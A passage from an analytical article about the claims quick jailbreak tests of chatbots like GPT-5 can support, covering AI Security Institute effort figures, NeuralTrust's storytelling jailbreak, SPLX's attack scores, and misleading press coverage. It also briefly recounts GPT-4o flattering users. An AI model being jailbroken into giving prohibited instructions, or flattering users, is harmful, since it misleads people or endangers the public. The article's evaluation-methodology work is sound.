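The number of people is also uncertain, but much less so than the failure rate. OpenAI notes that detecting rare conversations means tolerating some false positives. If 0.15 percent is the raw share of users flagged, and the system catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, the true share would be about 0.056 percent, or roughly 450,000 people. That would divide the table's one-exposure figures by a little under three, while the plausible failure rates differ by a factor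 of hundreds.

Some of the uncertainty is about what counts as a bad answer. Clinicians who rated answers on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

A screenshot of one bad answer is compatible with every row of the table. The answer may still be terrible for the person who received it, and a good reason to investigate. It can also show testers where to look. If it came late in a long conversation, for example, a test of single questions would miss such failures. OpenAI now has a separate test of long conversations, a setting it calls particularly challenging. But somebody has to measure the rate to find out whether the problem affects a hundred people a week or a hundred thousand, and only the developer can see the conversations.

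Campaign groups sometimes supply the missing rate from their own tests. Putting the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 53 percent for GPT-5 into the formula would give 636,000 bad answers a week. This assumes that distressed people write to ChatGPT the way the Center's researchers did, and that the model has the same safeguards in ChatGPT as in the test.

### The effort needed to find a failure

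Many people fall between the poisoner and the user who never meant to test anything. A teenager who gets a refusal may reword her question twice and give up, while a fraudster may keep trying all evening. Their chances of success depend on how much effort it takes to find a failure, which testers can measure in tries, hours of expert work or money. A failure rate on direct requests applies to people who make no effort to get around a refusal, while an existence claim holds even if a specialist needed a month to find the failure.

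By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so the systems differed only in how long they took to break, not in whether they could be broken. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on leading models released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to break the earlier model and more than seven hours to break the later one, which the Institute describes as about 40 times the effort. The expert found and used a publicly known weakness on the earlier model but had to develop a new method for the later one.

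Each figure comes from a single search, and luck affects how long a search takes. If a search had the same chance of finding a jailbreak every minute, search times for two equally well protected models would differ by a factor of 40 or more about once in 20 pairs. Real searches are probably less random than that, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The earlier model was also jailbroken through a public weakness, which suggests a real difference. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the factor of 40 is rough.

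The Institute decided when a jailbreak was good enough by measuring the share of harmful requests the model complied with. It cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The Institute also expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies as much between subjects and developers as between generations of models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. More capable models were hardly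 any safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and the Institute attributes the rest mostly to how much work each company put into its defences.

These differences help explain a common pattern at launches. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that looks very robust in its developer's report, and then people on Twitter quickly post toxic output from it. The report and the posts can both be accurate if the developer reported on the subjects it defends best and the posters picked one it hardly defends. Readers should check which subject a post concerns before deciding that the developer's report was wrong.

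In a more recent test, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for harmful content outside biology. This may mean that stronger defences have spread to hacking, though the two figures concern different models.

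Two groups' results seem to conflict for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. FAR.AI's leaderboard search found none on the same model. The Institute's specialists could invent new methods, while FAR.AI combined more than 60 techniques that were already public. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had also fixed the specific attacks the Institute reported. An effort figure is therefore specific to a model, a date and a kind of searcher. Someone who only copies published methods would probably fail where the Institute succeeded.

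When a search finds nothing, testers have to be careful about inferring how much it would cost to find a failure. FAR.AI infers in its release that finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 costs more than $14,200, because its search had spent that much without success. But the search may have failed by chance. If every dollar has the same chance of finding a jailbreak, spending $14,200 without finding one is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with an average cost as low as about $4,700. That is still about 17 times the $278 it took on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

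Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, everyone else needs less effort to use it. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale therefore rates how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak, from zero if this requires a large budget, privileged access or special equipment, to three if anyone can look it up. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the scale before then.

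A safeguard that an expert can break in seven hours still has some value. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so attackers may eventually get the same ability from a model without safeguards. The Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can delay this, giving governments and others time to prepare.

### If every model can be broken

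A person who accepts all of this may still see no reason to publish another jailbreak. The AI security researcher Javier Rando makes the strongest version of this objection in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025). He compares the field to the ImageNet contests, in which research groups competed for small gains in accuracy at classifying pictures. He complains that most new papers show that a variant of a known attack works slightly better on models already known to be vulnerable. He also sees little value in showing that a small change to an attack defeats a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

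Rando's objection was about academic papers, but it applies at least as well to quick tests. Suppose a reader already thinks there is a 99 percent chance that a new model can be jailbroken. A test result that is 100 times as likely if the model can be jailbroken as if it can't raises that only to 99.99 percent. She learns almost nothing from the existence claim, even though it is true and well supported.

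She can still learn a lot from a new kind of failure. She was 99 percent sure that some jailbreak works on the model. She might be only 10 percent sure of a more specific claim, such as that a jailbreak lets the model carry out a long cyberattack on its own. Evidence of the same strength would raise that to about 92 percent. Rando makes an exception for such cases. He wants papers that uncover new vulnerabilities, break a defence or model that its makers claim is robust, or explore new threats in new kinds of product, such as AI agents.

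A failure can also matter because it was already publicly known. In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a jailbreak already public for an earlier model still worked. This adds little to the science of jailbreaks, but it is evidence about how the developer responds to public warnings, which customers and regulators may care about more. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard made up of documented attacks that other leading developers already defend against, so a developer whose model fails it can't claim that nobody knows how to stop them. To show that a developer left a failure unpatched, a tester needs to know when the method became public or reached the company, and to repeat the test later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to collect reports of failures and publish how long each developer takes to fix them.

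A familiar kind of failure can also be important if it is severe. The fact that a jailbroken chatbot will explain how to make a petrol bomb is little reason to assume that it will also give an expert-level answer about a pathogen. A tester who gets such an answer, and has an expert confirm it, has found something new even if she used a well-known method.

The fact that an expert can break every model does not show how easy each one is to break. A reporter who gets dangerous answers from one chatbot in ten minutes, with a method she found online, has learned something she could not have learned from the Institute's record of breaking every system, because some of those systems took its experts hours. She can easily make her finding far more useful by recording when she started, how many prompts she sent and where she got the method.

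Rando reports that some colleagues defend even incremental work because it attracts people who may later make real advances. He largely agrees, but would rather see them start on more promising problems. Others replied that defences are improving. He accepts that systems have become more robust in practice, but says most of the gain comes from the many components that companies put around closed models, and that all systems have still been broken in some way. He also warns that as systems become more closed, outsiders find it harder to evaluate them and to tell whether anyone is solving the underlying problem.

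## Which conclusions of a quick test survive its flaws

A flaw that ruins a ranking may not affect an existence claim in the same article, though critics often treat the whole test as worthless. Most quick tests have several flaws, and the table covers eight common ones separately. "Survives" means the flaw gives no reason to doubt the claim, "weakens" means the claim needs further evidence, and "fails" means the test no longer supports the claim, which may still be true.

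| Flaw | Existence claim | Breadth claim | Rate claim | Comparison claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per prompt | Survives. One genuine failure is enough. | Survives. Trying many requests once shows breadth better than trying a few requests often. | Weakens. The rate covers people who ask once and ignores those who keep trying. | Weakens. Luck in single answers can create or hide a small gap. |
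| Hand-picked prompts | Survives. The prompt does not have to represent any others. | Weakens. The method may work best on the requests the tester developed it on. | Fails. The prompts reflect the tester's ideas and not what users type. | Weakens. The prompts may happen to suit one model. |
| Failed attempts not reported | Survives if someone has read the output carefully. | Fails. Successes alone cannot show how often the method fails. | Fails. The rate has no denominator. | Fails. One model may have had many more tries. |
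| No second model under the same conditions | Survives. Another model's failures would not undo this one. | Survives. Breadth concerns one model. | Survives. A rate describes one model. | Fails. There is nothing to compare. |
| Unknown version or settings | Weakens. Nobody knows exactly which system failed. | Weakens. The method may be broad only on that set-up. | Fails. A rate has a definite value only for a stated set-up. | Fails. The settings may explain the whole gap. |
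| No expert check of the content | Survives for "it answered", but fails for "its instructions work". | Weakens. Many of the answers may be useless. | Weakens. The judge's mistakes go into the count. | Weakens. The judge may make different mistakes on each model. |
| No check of what a search engine gives | Survives, unless the claim is that the model added something new. | Survives. The method works on as many requests as before. | Survives. The count of failures stays the same. | Survives between two models, but fails between a model and a search engine. |
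| Prompts withheld | Weakens. Outsiders cannot repeat the test. | Weakens. Readers cannot see how varied the requests were. | Weakens. Readers cannot see which requests the rate covers. | Weakens. Readers cannot check whether the prompts favoured one model. |

A test can have four of these flaws at once (one run, hand-picked prompts, no second model and no search-engine check) and still support a sound existence claim. Misjudging the output, testing the wrong system or leaving others no way to repeat the failure does much more damage. A tester who mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one has no claim left, but if the reply came from another system, she usually still has a true claim about that system. Withholding the prompts does not by itself prevent others from checking a failure, since the developer or a second tester could confirm it privately. They have nothing to confirm if the tester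 also withholds the output and omits the version.

A test of a later model shows how much a rate can depend on one setting. Promptfoo, which makes an open-source testing tool, attacked GPT-5.2 within hours of its release on 11 December 2025. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reports that multi-message jailbreaks succeeded in 161 of 205 cases (78.5 percent) with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the company repeated the test that afternoon with reasoning set to low, the rate fell to 61.8 percent. The attack program sent more prompts to the more resistant model, so the setting may matter even more than the drop suggests. A reader who did not know the setting could not interpret either rate, but both support the claim that jailbreaks of this kind often worked on GPT-5.2.

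### One conversation with GPT-5

NeuralTrust published its petrol-bomb conversation with GPT-5 on 8 August 2025, the day after the model's release. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, identified the version as gpt-5-chat. The firm had tested one objective by hand, and Jordà called the results "qualitative" and listed one "successful instance observed". He published some of the messages and removed the dangerous part of the reply.

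Jordà's main conclusion, that this method can draw harmful output from gpt-5-chat, stands. The missing text is a weakness, because readers cannot judge it. But Tenable, another security company, reported within a day of the launch that it had obtained the same kind of instructions with four questions, and it published screenshots. Tenable used a different method, so it did not repeat NeuralTrust's test, but its report made it much easier to believe that GPT-5 could fail in this way.

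The claim covers only prohibited content. Instructions for petrol bombs are easy to find elsewhere, and neither company tried to show that GPT-5 gave an attacker anything new.

Jordà also wrote that the style of the conversation "increased the likelihood" of success, and that some versions of it made more progress than others. These conclusions are unsupported because they compare rates and he published no counts. To test them, he could have held 20 conversations in the recommended style and 20 without it, which would usually be enough to detect a gap of 40 percentage points.

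He also concluded that filters looking for suspicious words or intentions in single messages are insufficient. This conclusion holds if his excerpt is complete, because "insufficient" means only that something gets past them, and one conversation did. That doesn't show that such filters rarely work. A filter that read the model's replies might have stopped the last one.

He closes by recommending red teaming and an "AI gateway" to reduce the problem. These may help, but the post describes no test of either, and NeuralTrust sells products of this kind.

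*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the company, reported a 45 percent success rate for an automated version over 12 tasks and seven models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. This is a rate over a defined set of tests, but it doesn't estimate the rate for gpt-5-chat, which was not among the models tested.

### A thousand attacks on GPT-5 and GPT-4o

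SPLX, a start-up that sells automated attack testing and protective prompts, published a much larger test on the same day. *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports results from more than 1,000 attack scenarios in three configurations: no system prompt, a "basic" prompt with generic safety instructions, and a "hardened" prompt from SPLX's own product. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. "Business alignment" covers behavior such as refusing off-topic tasks and not promoting competitors.

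| Configuration | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | GPT-5 | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| No system prompt | GPT-4o | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| Basic prompt | GPT-5 | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| Basic prompt | GPT-4o | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| Hardened prompt | GPT-5 | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| Hardened prompt | GPT-4o | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

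SPLX wrote that GPT-5's default safety was "shockingly low" and that the bare model was "nearly unusable" for businesses. The low scores stand as results of SPLX's test, but the judgement about businesses is weaker, because a business would normally write a system prompt. The business alignment score is also hard to interpret without one, since a model that hasn't been told to stick to banking does nothing wrong when it answers a question about football. Chouldechova and colleagues make the general point with a deliberately silly example, in which testers define a failure as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". The testers could measure this precisely, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

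The next conclusion was that a basic prompt greatly improves GPT-5. This holds for SPLX's attacks, since all three category scores rose by at least 41 points. SPLX also credited the prompt with better handling of hallucinations (invented facts), but it gave no hallucination score for the bare model. GPT-4o's security score, however, fell from about 82 to 52 with the basic prompt. Perhaps some attacks try to extract the system prompt, which a bare model doesn't have, though that should also have helped the bare GPT-5, which scored 2 on security.

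SPLX called the basic prompt "OpenAI's" in some places and a generic safety layer in another. The post contains no evidence that this prompt matches the instructions OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, so the conclusion that OpenAI's own prompt "leaves significant gaps" is unsupported as a claim about ChatGPT.

SPLX's claim that its hardened prompt brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels" does not fit its own results. Hardened GPT-5 scored 55 overall, and in SPLX's *Overview Page*, part of its product documentation, any overall score from 30 to 59.9 counts as high risk. Compared with the basic prompt, hardening raised GPT-5's security and business alignment scores but lowered its safety score by almost 6 points and its overall score by 2. The drop in safety may be chance. If each score were a plain pass rate from about 250 attacks, the 24-point gain in business alignment would be statistically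 significant, but a 6-point difference would not.

The overall score fell even though safety was the only category that got worse, and the hallucination score was 100 with both prompts. If SPLX calculated the overall score as a weighted average with fixed weights, safety must have counted more than twice as much as security and more than four times as much as business alignment. A company with different priorities could weight the same category scores differently and find that hardening helped.

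The ranking that drew most attention put hardened GPT-4o far above hardened GPT-5, at 97 to 55. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap. If the scores were pass rates, the gap would be highly significant even if the 1,000 attacks carried only as much information as 50 unrelated ones. The test therefore still supports the narrow conclusion that hardened GPT-4o did much better than hardened GPT-5 against SPLX's attacks, with SPLX's prompts and scoring.

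It is much less clear whether GPT-4o was safer in general. SPLX did not name the version of GPT-5, its settings or the judge. GPT-5 had been out for one day and GPT-4o for more than a year, so SPLX's hardened prompt may have suited the older model better. SPLX wrote that it used the same test suite for both models, but Zscaler, the security company whose documentation now covers the platform, says the platform's tools generate attacks with AI and vary them by target. The two models may therefore have received different prompts, which would rule out a paired analysis.

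OpenAI's own tests ranked the models differently. In the jailbreak test in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the fast version of GPT-5 scored within one percentage point of GPT-4o in all four categories. The reasoning version gave unsafe answers at most 0.5 percent of the time, compared with about 2 to 6 percent for GPT-4o. But OpenAI noted that the fast version had become worse at following its system prompt when a user's instructions conflicted with it, and promised a fix. That weakness overlaps with what SPLX's security score covers, so OpenAI's evidence partly supports SPLX's result if SPLX tested the fast version.

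SPLX also called GPT-4o "the most robust model" in its testing, but its post compares two models, so it supports only the claim that GPT-4o was the more robust of the two. SPLX's claim that disguised requests still work on GPT-5 is an existence claim, backed by one example about a bomb. The quotations of the reply that reached the press break off just as the model promises instructions, so they show only that it was willing to answer. The wording also differs between SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* and United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering*, so unless there were two replies, at least one quotation is inexact.

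SPLX inferred "systemic weaknesses across leading LLMs" because it had found similar failures in three other companies' models. Those findings support a shared weakness but don't show how often each model fails. SPLX ended by recommending monitoring while the model runs, which it called the only way to catch subtle failures, but the post reports no test of monitoring.

OpenAI did not dispute the scores in its reply. A spokesperson told CyberScoop (*Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?*, 2025) that the company had tested GPT-5 on StrongREJECT and was continually improving its safeguards, and OpenAI gave SC Media much the same statement. Like Moonshot's reply to Mindgard, these statements do not contradict the existence claims. The later tests of GPT-5 by NBC News and OpenAI did not repeat NeuralTrust's conversation or SPLX's attacks.

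### How "can" becomes "often"

SPLX gave GPT-5 an overall score of 11, which several outlets turned into a failure rate by subtracting it from 100. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) said the model "failed 89% of the time", and SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* reported an "89% jailbreak success rate". United Nations University reported that GPT-5 had failed 89 percent of "security tests", although SPLX's separate security score was 2.26.

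Subtracting a model's score from 100 doesn't give the share of attacks that succeeded, because the scores are weighted. SPLX's *Model Benchmarks* explains that failures in high-priority tests carry a larger penalty, and that those tests count for more in the category score. Suppose a model fails 60 percent of 500 high-priority attacks and 10 percent of 500 low-priority ones, or 35 percent of all the attacks. If each high-priority attack counts four times as much as a low-priority one, the score is 50, and a reporter who subtracts it from 100 will wrongly conclude that half the attacks succeeded. The overall score also includes off-topic answers and invented facts, which are not jailbreaks.

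A United Nations University article reported that GPT-5 with a basic prompt failed 43 percent of business alignment tests, but 43 was its score in that category. By the article's own method, the failure rate would have been 57 percent.

News coverage also overstated what NeuralTrust's single conversation showed. SecurityWeek's headline said two firms had jailbroken GPT-5 "With Ease". Cyber Security News' *GPT-5 Jailbroken With Echo Chamber and Storytelling Attacks* listed as a key takeaway that such attacks are highly effective compared with traditional methods, but Jordà's post for NeuralTrust compared no methods. Some of the exaggeration came from NeuralTrust itself, which SecurityWeek quoted as having run "controlled trials", although the post describes manual testing of one objective.

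Reports also turned existence claims into rankings. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) reported that NeuralTrust and SPLX had both concluded that GPT-5's exploitable weaknesses had grown along with its abilities. But NeuralTrust's GPT-5 test included no older model. According to *Security of AI*, an Auburn University mailing-list post, NeuralTrust had earlier claimed that its method succeeded on GPT-4o and other models over 90 percent of the time in half of the categories and over 40 percent in the rest. If those figures are right, one success on GPT-5 is no sign that it is more vulnerable than the older models.

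The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents recorded NeuralTrust's demonstration as an "AI Incident" on the ground that the system had directly led to harm. The harm was the text itself, and the entry names no victim. A machine wrote the assessment, which carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries will therefore include a redacted chatbot conversation among the events that harmed people.

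Selected examples have a similar effect. If a firm runs 1,000 attacks and prints only the most shocking reply, readers may take it as typical. Disclaimers don't always prevent such misreadings. Jordà wrote that he had tested one objective "to validate feasibility", but the headlines ignored it. Similarly, a tester who finds no problems may write that this does not prove the model safe, but if the launch depends on passing, people will treat the pass as proof.

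### The case for vivid examples

Someone might defend quick tests by arguing that companies fix what embarrasses them, and that a shocking transcript does more good than a careful estimate. Some evidence supports this. In spring 2025, users shared many examples of GPT-4o flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the new version and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. Nobody outside OpenAI had measured how often the flattery occurred, though the company's own data may also have influenced its decision.

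OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less, then checked a random sample of answers from early trials with real users. It estimated that flattery had fallen by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users, compared with the latest GPT-4o. The examples of flattery may have been enough to prompt this training, but they could not have shown whether it worked.

Developers don't always fix a flaw after it becomes public. One public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's next model. Exaggerating the success rate also adds little to a good example. A screenshot of GPT-5 explaining how to make a petrol bomb is just as embarrassing without a claim that 89 percent of attacks succeed.

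An unsupported ranking can also mislead customers. CyberInsider reported that GPT-4o had beaten GPT-5 "across all categories", but GPT-4o did not beat it on business alignment when the models were tested without a prompt. CyberInsider also noted that subscribers could switch back to GPT-4o for tasks where they preferred its security. Those subscribers would be using the model in ChatGPT, and SPLX's scores may not apply there because they came from SPLX's own configurations.

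### The cheapest repairs

A quick test can usually support one more kind of claim with little extra effort. Promptfoo's 4,229 prompts took about 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Claim | Cheapest step that repairs it |
|---|---|
| Existence | Have a second person read the output, record the exact version and settings, and rerun the failing prompt 20 times |
| Breadth | Try the unchanged method on ten new requests that someone else has chosen |
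| Rate | Count every attempt, publish successes and attempts, and describe the set of requests |
| Comparison | Run all the same prompts on the older model, with the same settings and number of tries |

Rerunning the prompt shows whether the failure behind an existence claim was a fluke. If the prompt fails in 12 of 20 reruns, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate is about 36 to 81 percent. If it fails in none of them, the rate could still be more than one in ten, but the original record is the only evidence for the claim. The tester should leave the original failure out of the count, because she chose the prompt for having failed.

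When an output is too dangerous to publish, a tester can show it to an expert or another testing group and publish their verdict. If she also wants to claim that the output helps an attacker, she can spend ten minutes looking for the same information with a search engine. If she finds it, the claim fails, but a search that short can't establish the claim.

Trying the method on ten new requests gives a rough idea of how broadly it works. If eight succeed, the confidence interval for the success rate is about 44 to 97 percent, so the method works beyond the original request, but it could work on anywhere from about half the subject to nearly all of it. If the tester has to adjust the method for one of the new requests, she should count that request as a failure of the original method.

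Estimating a rate sometimes takes even less work, because the data already exist. SPLX's platform shows how many attacks each model passed and failed in every kind of test. Publishing those counts beside the weighted scores would have given reporters an actual failure rate to quote. Testing the same harmful requests without a jailbreak, as Promptfoo did, shows how much of the rate is due to the jailbreak. In Promptfoo's first run, 9 of 210 direct requests succeeded.

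Comparisons between models need the most care, because they are biased if the tester uses only prompts on which one model has already failed. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts to a new model, finds 30 failures, and sends only those 30 prompts to an older model. If both models have a 30 percent chance of failing on any prompt, the older model will fail on about 9 of the 30, and the new one will look more than three times worse although they are equally safe. If she sent the 30 prompts to the new model again, it too would fail on about 9. She can avoid the bias by sending all 100 prompts to both models.

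NeuralTrust could have repeated its conversation 20 times each with gpt-5-chat and GPT-4o in an afternoon. The models' replies would have differed each time, so the testers could not have sent identical messages, but they could have followed the same written procedure and stopped after the same number of messages. With 20 conversations per model, only a large difference between the models would have shown up.

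Reporters can correct one error without running any tests by including the count. They can replace "GPT-5.2 fails 79 percent of safety tests" with the slightly longer but accurate "Jailbreaks worked on GPT-5.2 in 161 of 205 attempts with reasoning off".
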